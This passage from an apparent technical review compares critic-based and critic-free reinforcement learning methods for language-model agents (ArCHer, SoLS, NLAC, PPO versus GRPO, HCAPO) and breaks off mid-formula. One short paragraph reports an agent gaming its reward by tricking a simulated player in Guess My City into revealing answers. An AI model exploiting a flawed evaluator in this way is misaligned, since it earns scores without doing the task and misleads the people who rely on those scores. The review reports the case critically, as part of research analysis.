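*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) builds an agent-training method on this idea. It divides the task into two levels. At the upper level, an action is a whole turn, such as a question or a search query, and a critic learns the value of each turn. At the lower level, an action is a single token, and a policy gradient trains the language model to write turns that the critic scores highly.

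Each round begins with the current policy making 128 new attempts, or 512 on the shopping site WebShop. ArCHer adds every turn to the buffer as a record of the state $s$, the turn $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. It then makes 50 updates to the critic, using records from the whole buffer. Leaving out the discount, the targets are

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + V(s') \qquad\qquad V(s) \leftarrow Q(s,a'), \quad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)$$

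The first target uses the recorded turn. The second uses a new turn $a'$ that the current policy generates from the old state, so $V$ changes with the policy. Since $V$ averages over the turns the policy would generate, ArCHer does not take a maximum over possible turns.

The round ends with three policy updates. ArCHer again takes states from the buffer and has the policy write a new turn in each. It then applies REINFORCE, with the critic's advantage in place of the reward:

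$$\hat g = \sum_{i} \bigl(Q(s,a) - V(s)\bigr)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^i \mid s, a^{1:i-1})$$

Here $a^i$ is the $i$-th token of the turn. All tokens in a turn get the same credit, but credit can differ between turns in the same attempt. ArCHer updates the policy with REINFORCE, but it is still value-based because the critic's scores alone determine which turns the update makes more likely.

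The agent never sends these new turns to the environment, so the critic may have to score a turn that was never tried from that state, which exposes ArCHer to extrapolation error. To limit this error, ArCHer trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, and it trains them for 10 or 20 rounds before it first changes the policy. Fresh attempts also correct the critic in later rounds. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of policy update on a fixed log of Twenty Questions games, without fresh attempts, the agent's score fell to −20, the lowest possible.

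ArCHer was tested on five tasks: a detective text adventure, WebShop, Twenty Questions with 157 possible words, a version of Twenty Questions with 10 words, and Guess My City with 100 cities. The policy was a GPT-2 model with about 100 million parameters, and the critic was built on RoBERTa-base, another small language model. ArCHer matched the best other method on the detective game and beat all the others on the remaining four tasks. In WebShop, it also beat the much larger GPT-3.5 with expert-written prompts.

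Part of the agent's score on Guess My City may come from exploiting the simulated player. The agent learned to trick the player into revealing the city's name, so the researchers replaced any such answer with a refusal. In a sample conversation from the end of training, the agent still repeated a garbled question and got a "yes".

### What the factor of 100 measures

Zhou and colleagues claim that ArCHer is about 100 times more sample-efficient than PPO. Their figure comes from Twenty Questions, where PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to raise its average score just above −17 and ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000.

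The comparison measures the amount of interaction with the game, not the amount of computation. ArCHer makes many critic updates per round and has to generate new turns for them. The study doesn't report how long ArCHer and PPO took to reach the same score.

PPO's settings also contribute to the gap. It collected 2,048 attempts per round because it didn't improve stably with fewer than 1,024 per update. If a sample is one attempt, ArCHer passed −17 before PPO would have finished collecting its first round. PPO made 20 passes over each round's data before discarding it, so it reused only recent data. Its discount and lambda were both 0.95. If these apply per token, a reward 100 tokens later gets almost no weight. ArCHer also uses a discount of 0.95 in this game, but applies it per turn.

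A score of −17 is also easy to reach. Plain imitation of the game log scored −16.8 in a separate experiment, and both agents started from a model that had imitated this log. ArCHer's sample count is also puzzling, because the listed settings give it 2,560 attempts (20 rounds of 128) before the first policy update, yet it supposedly reached −17 in fewer than 1,000. Perhaps the early rounds didn't all collect new attempts, or the starting policy was already close to −17.

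The learning curves support the claim that this PPO setup was far behind ArCHer after the same amount of play, but the factor of 100 shouldn't be taken as a general difference in sample efficiency between the two methods. PPO's published settings cover only the three guessing games, in which the agent loses a point every turn. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the two compare when the only reward comes at the end.

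### A new critic for an old policy

ArCHer trains its critic before the policy because the part of the critic that predicts values starts from random weights, so its early scores are mostly noise. Training on those scores could damage the policy, which is a language model that starts with some knowledge of the task. *SAC-GLAM* (Gaven, Romac and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with Flan-T5-base, a language model with about 250 million parameters.

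SAC-GLAM adapts soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that also rewards the policy for keeping its choices somewhat random. The language model assigns a probability to each valid command, and the critic, a small network on top of the model, predicts each command's value. Gaven and colleagues found that the critic learned best when it received the command together with the observation and when its training also updated the language model's weights.

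SAC-GLAM's test environment, Playground-Text, has 8,470 tasks, such as growing one object and then picking up another. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. It rarely completes a long task at first, but SAC-GLAM can relabel its failures as successes at other tasks. If the agent was told to grow a lion but picked up a red rose, SAC-GLAM also stores that part of the attempt in its buffer as a success at picking up a red rose. The simulator supplies the descriptions of what the agent achieved.

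The comparison method, PPO-GLAM, used the same language model. Over 400,000 steps, SAC-GLAM without relabelling learned more per step than PPO-GLAM but took longer in real time. With relabelling, it needed even fewer steps and took about as long as PPO-GLAM. In this environment, reusing attempts reduced the number of steps needed but not the computing time. That is worthwhile when each step takes several seconds, but not in a fast simulator.

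PPO didn't benefit from relabelling. Changing the goal in the prompt means that the policy that collected the data would have given the action a different probability, so PPO's clipping no longer works as intended. Gaven and colleagues tried keeping only new goals that were steps towards the original one, and also tried moving the clipping range, but the best version did no better than PPO without relabelling.

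Playground-Text is a favourable environment for a critic. The agent chooses only from valid commands, and each observation describes the whole state, so different attempts can reach exactly the same state. An agent that writes free text has neither advantage.

### Why failures are harder to learn from than successes

Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues (2025), in *Succeed or Learn Slowly*, trained an agent to operate Android apps by writing its actions as text. They argue that negative advantages are dangerous for such a model because it has a very large vocabulary. The reason lies in how a language model turns scores into probabilities. If the model writes token $a$ and the token gets advantage $A$, a small policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the scores $z$ by

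$$\Delta z_a = \eta A\,(1 - p_a) \qquad\qquad \Delta z_j = -\eta A\, p_j \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

where $p$ is a token's current probability. A positive advantage raises one token and lowers all the others, including the nonsensical ones. A negative advantage does the reverse. It lowers the token that was wrong and raises everything else, with no information about which token would have been right.

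Suppose a model choosing an action gives "click" a probability of 90%, other valid actions 8% in total, and the rest of its vocabulary 2%. A series of failures then pushes "click" down to 10%. If the other tokens keep their proportions, the other valid actions rise to 72% and the invalid tokens to 18%, although nothing in training favoured invalid tokens. SAC-GLAM avoids this because it chooses only among valid commands.

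The factor $1 - p_a$ makes matters worse. It shrinks the updates to a token with a positive advantage as that token approaches certainty, but enlarges the updates to a token with a negative advantage as that token becomes rare. Fresh sampling limits the damage because the agent soon stops writing the rare token. But if a buffer kept supplying old failures, the large updates would continue unless the algorithm gave less weight to actions that had become unlikely.

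Succeed or Learn Slowly (SoLS) always updates the policy on actions with a positive advantage, but updates it on an action with a negative advantage only while that action's probability is within 20% of what it was when the agent took it. Its replay buffer holds up to 50 steps per task, all from successful attempts, and each update combines 100 fresh steps with 50 replayed ones.

SoLS trains its critic on Monte Carlo returns and uses it only as a baseline. Unlike ArCHer, SoLS therefore can't give positive credit to a useful step in a failed attempt when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

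The policy was Llama-3-8B, which had first imitated people using other apps. The experiments used 80 tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark for both reinforcement learning and evaluation:

| Method | Replays successes | Rule for negative advantages | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | No | None | 22.1% |
| PPO | No | Clipped | 28.3% |
| A2C | Yes | Always learns from them | 32.1% |
| DigiRL | Yes | Filters out steps with low advantage | 38.8% |
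| SoLS | Yes | Learns only within the 20% range | 51.3% |

A2C, an older policy gradient method with a critic, differs here from SoLS only in how it treats negative advantages. The 19-point gap between them is therefore good evidence that unrestricted negative updates hurt performance. But the averages come from three evaluation runs, which don't show how much the results would vary if Papoudakis and colleagues repeated the training.

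PPO's clipping already gives it much of the same protection against failures as SoLS, so SoLS's advantage over PPO probably has another cause. Clipping also limits how much PPO learns from a success, and SoLS has no such limit. SoLS beat PPO even when neither replayed any attempts, which suggests that this difference matters too.

### A critic that writes its predictions

A numerical critic's score can show that an action is likely to fail, but not why. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the number with text. Its method, NLAC, uses one language model as both policy and critic, with a different prompt for each role. Given a state and an action, the critic writes a short prediction of what will happen later in the attempt. It then judges whether the action was the best one and, if not, suggests an improvement.

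One example comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent is about to change a customer's order. The critic predicts that the change will succeed but the customer will then ask for a second change, which the system won't allow. The revised action is to first ask the customer whether anything else needs changing.

The critic learns by a textual version of TD. For each recorded step, an older copy of the model receives the environment's actual reply and predicts how the attempt will continue. It then combines the reply and the prediction into one description of the future, which the critic is trained to produce without access to the reply. A warning about a later problem can therefore move back one step at a time, as a numerical value does in ordinary TD. Each target needs only one recorded step, so it can come from an old attempt.

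In NLAC, the model writes an action, the critic comments on it, and the model revises the action in response. Training then makes the policy more likely to write the revised action straight away, without using a policy gradient. This also avoids the problem with negative advantages, because each update moves the policy towards a specific action. But the agent hasn't tried the revised action, so the method depends on the critic's forecast and on the model's ability to use it.

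Hong and colleagues compared NLAC with PPO and GRPO using two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and QwQ-32B. PPO's critic served as a baseline here. The τ-bench agents trained only on retail cases, so the airline results test transfer to a new domain. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Method | Twenty Questions, 7B | Retail, 7B | Airline, 7B | Twenty Questions, 32B | Retail, 32B | Airline, 32B |
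|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.2 | 31 | 14 | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
| GRPO | 18.4 | 32 | 11 | 25.6 | 49 | 39 |
| Text critic picks among sampled actions | 24.2 | 29 | 19 | 31.4 | 51 | 36 |
| NLAC, fresh attempts only | 26.0 | 42 | 22 | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |
| NLAC, half of each batch replayed | 26.4 | 39 | 21 | 30.8 | 58 | 41 |

NLAC had a clear advantage with the smaller model and a more modest one on τ-bench with the larger model. On single-step maths problems, where the critic has no later steps to predict, NLAC beat PPO with the smaller model (56.2% to 52.3%) but scored slightly lower with the larger one (72.7% to 73.4%).

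In the version in the third row, the critic also writes its judgements, but training uses them only to select the best of several actions the policy sampled. This did slightly worse than PPO on the retail tasks with both models, so NLAC's improvement there seems to come mainly from revising the action, which lets the policy learn actions it wouldn't have sampled.

On held-out retail cases with the larger model, the text critic's judgements explained 33% of the variation in outcomes, up from 18% before training. A numerical critic trained on Monte Carlo returns from the same attempts explained more, 41%, so better reward prediction doesn't fully account for the better policy.

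NLAC was also unstable over long training. All runs eventually collapsed to a score of 0, as the model lost the ability to follow the prompts for its different roles. Hong and colleagues stopped training before this happened. Penalties for moving away from the original model prevented the collapse, but the extra training they allowed brought little improvement.

### Reused data, turn-level credit and bootstrapping

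Most of these comparisons change several things at once. ArCHer, for instance, differs from PPO by reusing old data, assigning credit to whole turns and bootstrapping across turns. Some of the experiments let us consider these sources of improvement separately.

The evidence is strongest for reusing data from earlier attempts. The last two rows of the NLAC table use the same algorithm, but the version with replay needs half as many fresh attempts to reach similar final scores, within about three points on every task. Hong and colleagues also estimate that NLAC needs up to nine times fewer samples per gradient step than PPO or GRPO on τ-bench, partly because common training setups discard groups with too many failures. This estimate doesn't measure how many samples each method needs to reach the same score.

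In the app-control experiments, replay improved the final SoLS agent, apparently by about 12 points, since SoLS without replay performed about as well as DigiRL with replay. This gain didn't require bootstrapping, because SoLS uses its critic only as a baseline.

ArCHer's own test of replay is less informative. On Guess My City, learning was unstable when the buffer held only the latest 48 attempts, but enlarging the buffer beyond a certain size made no difference. A buffer of 48 can't hold even one round of 128 attempts, so the instability may come from too little data rather than a lack of old data. Reuse alone doesn't explain ArCHer's results, however. A method without a critic kept a buffer of the same size and imitated the best 10% of its attempts. It learned quickly at first, then levelled off below ArCHer on the four harder tasks.

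Nobody tested turn-level credit by itself. Zhou and colleagues prove that the worst-case bound on the error in a critic's advantages is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times as large for a token-level critic as for a turn-level one, where $\gamma$ is the discount and $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With a discount of 0.95 and 64 tokens, the factor is about 7.6. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors could differ much less. Zhou and colleagues also tried Q-learning on single tokens, which never scored above zero, but that method differs in more than the length of an action. SAC-GLAM and PPO-GLAM both treat a whole command as one action, so turn-level credit can't explain the difference between them.

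How credit is assigned to tokens within a turn also matters. Adding a token-level baseline critic to ArCHer greatly improved its results on Guess My City, where turns are longer and more varied. REINFORCE gives every token in a turn the same credit, which becomes noisier as turns get longer.

To test bootstrapping, Zhou and colleagues trained ArCHer's critic on Monte Carlo returns instead. The agent learned faster at first but then failed to improve reliably. This fits the hub example, in which the observed return becomes misleading as the policy changes. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of bootstrapping, because the Monte Carlo version also used a smaller buffer, limited to attempts from the three latest policies.

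SAC-GLAM shows the same trade-off. Its critic worked best when the training targets used actual rewards for three steps and the critic's own estimate after that. With five steps, training became unstable. Using real rewards from more steps carries information back faster, but it also includes more actions that the current policy might no longer take.

Bootstrapping therefore seems most useful for reusing failed attempts. SoLS doesn't need it because it replays only successes, but its buffer would stay nearly empty on a task the agent almost never completes. τ-bench is closest to that case, since most early attempts with NLAC failed. The τ-bench experiments don't include a text critic trained without bootstrapping, or an untrained one whose comments guide the revisions, so they don't show how much of NLAC's success depends on the TD-like training.

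## Does a critic carry a final reward across a long task better?

GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit. In a long attempt, most steps have little to do with how it ended, so equal credit makes the update noisy. A critic can reduce this noise but adds errors of its own. Whether it helps overall depends on how long the task is, how accurate the critic is and how many attempts each update uses.

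### Why more steps make the update noisier

In a hypothetical task of 100 steps, the agent picks one of two options at each step with equal probability. Only the choice at step 41 affects the outcome, with one option leading to success and the other to failure. The policy has one adjustable preference per step. With a group mean of 0.5, GRPO gives every step of a successful run +0.5 and every step of a failed run −0.5.

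At step 41, every attempt moves the preference in the right direction, because successes reinforce the good option and failures discourage the bad one. At each of the other 99 steps, the update moves the preference just as far, but in a random direction. These random movements average out over many attempts, but in a single attempt their total variance is 99 times the squared length of the useful movement.

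The noise scale, $\nu$, is the variance of the update from one attempt divided by the squared length of the average update. Here it is 99, and it would be 199 if the task had 200 steps and still only one of them mattered.

An accurate critic would put the chance of success at 0.5 until step 41, and at 1 or 0 from then on. If it is used as a baseline ($\lambda = 1$), the 59 steps after step 41 get no credit because the outcome is already certain, which reduces the noise scale to 40. With full bootstrapping ($\lambda = 0$), the 40 earlier steps get no credit either, and the noise disappears. A baseline therefore removes noise only from steps after the outcome is settled, while bootstrapping can also remove it from earlier steps.

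Wei and colleagues prove a more general upper bound for REINFORCE without a baseline. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the update from one attempt is at most $CH$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ is an upper bound on the average squared size of one step's contribution before it is multiplied by the reward. The bound is proportional to $H$ because these contributions are uncorrelated, so their average squared sizes add up. The noise scale can therefore grow in proportion to task length, but it grows more slowly if the average update is also larger on longer tasks.

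### Why more attempts cannot correct a biased critic

Now suppose the critic makes one mistake. At step 10, where the choice doesn't affect the reward, it raises its prediction by 0.25 if the agent takes the first option and lowers it by 0.25 if the agent takes the second. It corrects the prediction one step later. At $\lambda = 0$, every update pushes the agent towards the first option at step 10, half as strongly as it pushes towards the good option at step 41. This push is a bias, so adding more attempts to the batch doesn't remove it.

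Wei and colleagues compare noise and bias by measuring how well the direction of an update matches the direction that would increase the expected reward fastest. They focus on direction because common optimizers make the length of a step largely independent of the size of the gradient. Their approximation is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\bigr] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

$g$ is the true gradient, and $\hat g_B$ is the estimate from a batch of $B$ attempts. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The alignment $c$ is the cosine between the true gradient and the average estimate. Larger batches shrink $\nu/B$, so the expected cosine rises towards $c$ but can't exceed it.

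In the example, GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 99$. The bootstrapped critic with its one mistake has $c \approx 0.89$ and $\nu = 0.2$. The formula gives these expected cosines:

| Attempts per update | GRPO | Bootstrapped critic with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| 128 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 395 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2,048 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

GRPO catches up at a batch size of

$$B^* = \frac{c_{\text{critic}}^2\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - c_{\text{GRPO}}^2\,\nu_{\text{critic}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}^2 - c_{\text{critic}}^2} = \frac{0.8 \cdot 99 - 0.2}{1 - 0.8} = 395$$

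If the task had 200 steps instead of 100, the crossover would move to a batch size of 795. If it still had 100 steps but the critic's mistake were 0.1 instead of 0.25, the crossover would move to 2,474. So bootstrapping keeps its advantage up to larger batch sizes when the task is longer or the critic is more accurate.

If the same flawed critic were used only as a baseline, its alignment would be 1 and its noise scale about 40. GRPO would then approach it as batches grew, but never overtake it.

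### PPO against GRPO in more than 1,200 runs

Wei and colleagues tested this account in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They kept the policy's training objective the same and varied how they estimated advantages, using either GRPO or PPO with the three lambda settings described earlier (heavy, moderate and light bootstrapping).

Two simulated control tasks allowed them to change the length of a task and keep everything else fixed. In Pendulum, the agent swings up a pole and balances it. In HalfCheetah, it makes a jointed robot run. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, and the agent received its total reward only at the end. Each combination had five training runs of 5,000 updates. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO led or drew level:

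| Task and length | Heavy bootstrapping | Moderate | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
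| HalfCheetah, 25 | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Level at 16,384 | PPO still ahead at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |

Longer episodes generally favoured PPO, and so did the more complex robot. In three of the six rows, PPO lost its lead at a smaller batch size with heavy bootstrapping than with light bootstrapping, and the reverse happened in none. One would expect this if heavy bootstrapping introduced more bias.

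The researchers also measured noise and bias directly by estimating the true gradient from about two million attempts at selected points in training and comparing it with each method's estimate from a smaller batch. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah as episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment with the true gradient than GRPO, but it had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. The cosine formula predicted the results for smaller batches with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

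In the control tasks, PPO at $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of lightly bootstrapped PPO at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline was therefore enough for nearly all of PPO's advantage over GRPO, and passing the reward back through the critic's predictions made little difference. A baseline may work better in control tasks than in a coding task, because the critic received the reward accumulated so far as an extra input, so its predictions could account for how much of the final score was already settled. A coding task graded by a hidden test that only passes or fails at the end has no such running total.

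### What happened with terminal agents

Wei and colleagues ran their language-model experiments on short maths problems and the terminal tasks introduced earlier. On the maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The best PPO version led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. At a batch size of 1,024, GRPO scored 48.3%, level with the two PPO versions that bootstrapped less and two points above the one that bootstrapped heavily.

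The terminal agent, with 4 billion parameters, took 26 to 30 turns per attempt on average. Its scores below are averages over two test benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 18.0%:

| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, moderate bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods were level at 2,048. Moderately bootstrapped PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. The 91 GPU-hours exclude about 50 for training the critic beforehand, which several runs shared. Even if all 50 were counted toward one run, PPO would need less than half of GRPO's computing time. With 2,048 attempts per update, however, GRPO reached the same score with 18% to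 29% less computation.

This is the most direct evidence in favour of critics on long agent tasks, but several features of the experiment limit what it supports:

- **Extra information.** The critic received the hidden grading tests and the target state of the machine as inputs. An operator with automatic tests could supply these too, but many agent tasks have no such material. In maths, a critic without the reference solution explained much less of the variation in outcomes near the end of an answer (53% against 97%), yet the trained policies scored within 0.3 points of each other. Wei and colleagues report no such check for terminal agents.
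- **One training run.** Each terminal result comes from a single run. The reported uncertainty covers repeated evaluation of the finished model, so it doesn't show how much another run of the same method would differ.
- **Several differences from maths.** Terminal agents reached parity at a larger batch size than maths models, as the account predicts for longer tasks. But the two settings also had different models, rewards and training procedures. Only the control experiments isolate length.

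PPO also trained on more tasks per update than GRPO. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so it made 16 attempts at each task, while PPO made one. With 128 attempts per update, GRPO covered 8 tasks and PPO covered 128. Over 200 updates, GRPO could see at most 1,600 of the roughly 14,000 training tasks, whereas PPO had enough attempts to cover them all. In maths and control, a group size of 16 gave GRPO nearly the best gradient direction of the sizes tested, but that measurement doesn't include the benefit of seeing more tasks over a whole run. Part of PPO's lead may come from this wider coverage of tasks rather than from better credit for individual steps.

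Running PPO at $\lambda = 1$ on the terminal tasks would help separate these explanations, because it would remove bootstrapping but keep the variety of tasks and the changing baseline. The existing results don't clearly favour more bootstrapping, since moderate bootstrapping did better with 128 attempts per update and light bootstrapping did better with 512.

### PPO does not always beat GRPO on agents

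Earlier comparisons on agents gave mixed results. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, collected figures from the GiGPO experiments for the household tasks of ALFWorld and the shopping tasks of WebShop:

| Model and task | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 54.4% | 72.8% |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 51.5% | 56.8% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 80.4% | 77.6% |
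| 7B, WebShop | 68.7% | 66.1% |

PPO was far behind on ALFWorld with the smaller model. With the larger model, it was ahead on both tasks, but its lead was small compared with the variation between training runs. PPO and GRPO were also close on the customer-service tasks used to test NLAC.

Wei and colleagues cite two other comparisons in which PPO did better than GRPO over longer horizons. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) compared them on classical control tasks, and *Turn-PPO* (2026) on agents that act over several turns. Wei and colleagues also note that most favourable reports about critics come from a single batch size. For example, single-rollout asynchronous optimization, a 2026 method that trains a critic and samples one attempt per task, used a batch of 128. In the terminal experiments, PPO had a clear lead at that batch size but none at 2,048, so a result at 128 is weak evidence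 about larger training runs.

### Why critics had a poor record on long reasoning

Many developers dropped critics after working with long chains of reasoning, where a model may write thousands of tokens before anyone scores the answer. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) replaced the learned critic with extra sampling. It has the model finish its answer several times from an intermediate point and uses the average reward as the value of that point. This estimate is unbiased, but each one requires several more completions.

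*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) kept the critic but trained it before the policy and used observed outcomes as its targets, so that the signal from the final reward doesn't fade before it reaches earlier steps. Wei and colleagues adopted both measures. Their success with PPO therefore shows that it can work with a carefully prepared critic. Some earlier failures may have occurred because the critics started with poor estimates.

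PPO can also do badly when its critic is only a baseline. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two models on maths problems using PPO with $\lambda = 1$. The smaller model's average score on five benchmarks fell from 45.0% to 44.1% with PPO but rose to 47.1% with GRPO. The larger model's average rose from 52.5% to 56.4% with PPO and to 57.4% with GRPO.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call the tail effect. Their critic gave correct and incorrect answers similar values until near the end, so its values did not show which earlier steps had made the difference. In the 100-step example, such a critic would predict 0.5 until the last step. At $\lambda = 0$, the last step would get all the credit and the decisive choice at step 41 would get none, even with unlimited attempts.

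At $\lambda = 1$, however, the tail effect doesn't explain why PPO would do worse than GRPO, because every step before the last would still get +0.5 in a success and −0.5 in a failure, as in GRPO. A more plausible cause is noise from a critic whose predictions fluctuate from token to token.

SPPO's remedy was to have the critic read only the question and predict the chance of solving it. Every token in an answer then gets the same advantage, which is the observed reward minus that prediction. SPPO scored 48.1% with the smaller model and 58.1% with the larger, using one answer per question where GRPO used eight. It reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster. A critic much smaller than the policy worked equally well, scoring 58.6%. The critic helped here by replacing the group of answers, but it did not assign credit within an answer.

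Estimating values in the middle of an answer is harder, and a larger critic may not solve the problem. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict a single fixed policy's success from its partial solutions. The average error was similar across sizes but varied considerably between repetitions.

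Shan and colleagues suspect that the usual design is at fault, because an ordinary critic produces its number in a single pass through the network, while judging a partial solution may require several steps of reasoning. Results from complexity theory suggest that a single pass can't compute some value functions, however large the network. Their alternative critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent success rate, since a stronger model is more likely to finish the same partial solution correctly. This critic predicted values more accurately, and the policy trained with it eventually outperformed those trained with an ordinary critic or without one. The experiments covered maths, where a partial solution contains all the information the critic needs, whereas a terminal agent's history may omit relevant facts about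 the machine.

### Updating before the task ends

Wen and colleagues' method for maths proofs relies much more on its critic. The method restarts from partial solutions and can train the model on 10,000-token continuations, even if they don't finish the proof.

Wen and colleagues limit this to problems on which the critic has been accurate. A problem qualifies when it meets three conditions:

1. The critic's average error over all problems in the last five training steps is below 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1.
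2. Its last recorded error on this particular problem is below 0.18.
3. The policy has already solved the problem at least once.

On other problems, the model finishes its attempts and the policy learns from the real scores. The critic is the same language model as the policy, but it gets a different prompt. Where possible, that prompt includes a successful solution from an earlier attempt. Including one reduced the critic's error at every checkpoint tested.

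The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 20.57% on 60 olympiad problems, compared with 18.50% for GRPO. It passed GRPO's peak after 90 training steps instead of 120 and used 2.5 times less computation to generate text. A version of GRPO that restarted from partial solutions but always finished them did much worse with the same computation, so the restarts alone don't explain the gain.

The 2.5-fold saving covers only the generation of new text, not the critic's calls, the language model that graded the proofs, or the weight updates. The advantage also depends on the measure. When Wen and colleagues counted the best of 16 proofs per problem instead of the average, their method still reached a given score with less computation, but it levelled off at about the same score as GRPO.

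Several variants show how much the method depends on controlling the critic's errors. Without the check on individual problems, and with the critic used everywhere, the score fell from 13.56% at step 30 to 13.10% at step 40. A comparable run with the check reached 15.33% by step 40. The comparison is short, but the difference is large for so few steps.

Performance was also worse with shorter chunks of 2,000 tokens, where the score peaked at 16.62% and had fallen to 13.57% by step 120. A full proof can be 50,000 tokens long, so a value passes back through at most five chunks of 10,000 tokens but up to 25 chunks of 2,000. Each extra chunk gives the critic another chance to introduce an error. Shorter chunks also change a proof less, so the critic has to detect smaller differences in value. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the lower score could also come from the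 spacing of the restart points, which changed with the chunk length.

The method samples 16 continuations of the same partial solution and subtracts their average score from each score, so the advantages don't change if the critic overrates all 16 by the same amount. This probably mattered early in training. At step 40, the critic's average score was 0.18 too high in groups where it had scored every continuation. By step 57, the excess had fallen to 0.03.

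The experiment is good evidence that a critic can sometimes replace the final reward for a large share of updates. It doesn't show that the same would work for agents that interact with an environment. A developer can restart a proof by giving the model the text written so far. Restarting a terminal session at turn 20 also requires restoring the files and running programs as they were then. A conversation with a human customer can't be restarted. Wen and colleagues also had to revisit the same problems repeatedly to check the critic's accuracy on each one, which may be impractical with a large and varied set of tasks.

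### Finer credit without training a critic

A critic-free update can carry more information than the single credit value it assigns to an attempt. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that when GRPO adjusts the weights, signals from later tokens also flow back to earlier positions through the network's attention layers. On average, these signals equal the gradient of the value in an idealized model without discrete tokens, but only approximate it with real tokens. GRPO still gives the same advantage to a useful command and a useless one in the same attempt.

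Tan and colleagues assign different credit to different steps by using the outcome after it is known. Their method, HCAPO, builds on an older idea called hindsight credit assignment. It asks how much more likely an action becomes once we know that the attempt succeeded:

$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the action given success, and the denominator is its ordinary probability under the policy. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals $Q(s_t,a_t)/V(s_t)$, so it contains the same information as an accurate critic. In the program-repair example, finding the faulty function raised the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.60, so the ratio is 2.

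HCAPO estimates the numerator by adding the successful final state to the language model's prompt and measuring the probability the model then assigns to each recorded action. The model generates no new text, so this takes only about 8% of training time. HCAPO multiplies the discounted reward by the ratio, normalizes the result and adds it to GRPO's usual credit. In successful attempts, it sets any negative correction to zero.

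With the 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Its WebShop attempts also shortened from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. These gains are larger than any difference between PPO and GRPO for that model size. But GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same state, reached 90.8% and 72.8%, so the results don't show that hindsight works better than matching states.

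HCAPO also departs from the theory in a way that could misdirect credit. It divides each action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability of all actions in the attempt, rather than by that action's ordinary probability. Suppose a routine action has a probability of 0.9 with or without knowledge of the outcome, while a crucial one rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The correct ratios are 1 and 6. HCAPO would divide both hindsight probabilities by their average of 0.75 and get 1.2 and 0.8, which ranks the routine action above the crucial one. The good results suggest that such cases were too rare to outweigh the method's benefit on these benchmarks, but a task that depends on one unusual action could be harder for it.

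Unlike a bootstrapped critic, HCAPO also can't single out useful steps in a failed attempt if failure earns a reward of 0, because 0 multiplied by any ratio is still 0. For example, it can't credit an agent for finding the faulty function if the agent later broke another feature.

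## What does a critic do with a wrong reward?

An operator who scores an agent with hidden tests wants working code, but some bad programs pass the tests and some good ones fail. Policy gradients and critics both learn from the score rather than from what the operator wanted. A critic that predicts the score perfectly therefore gives high values to bad programs that pass. The methods can still differ in how they generalize an error in the score and in whether they add errors of their own.

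### How an error reaches earlier steps

Write the training reward as $r + e$, where $r$ is the reward the operator intended and $e$ is the reward error. With hidden tests, $e$ is zero until the last step, where it is +1 for a false success and −1 for a false failure. If the agent continues with policy $\pi$, the Q-function for the training reward is

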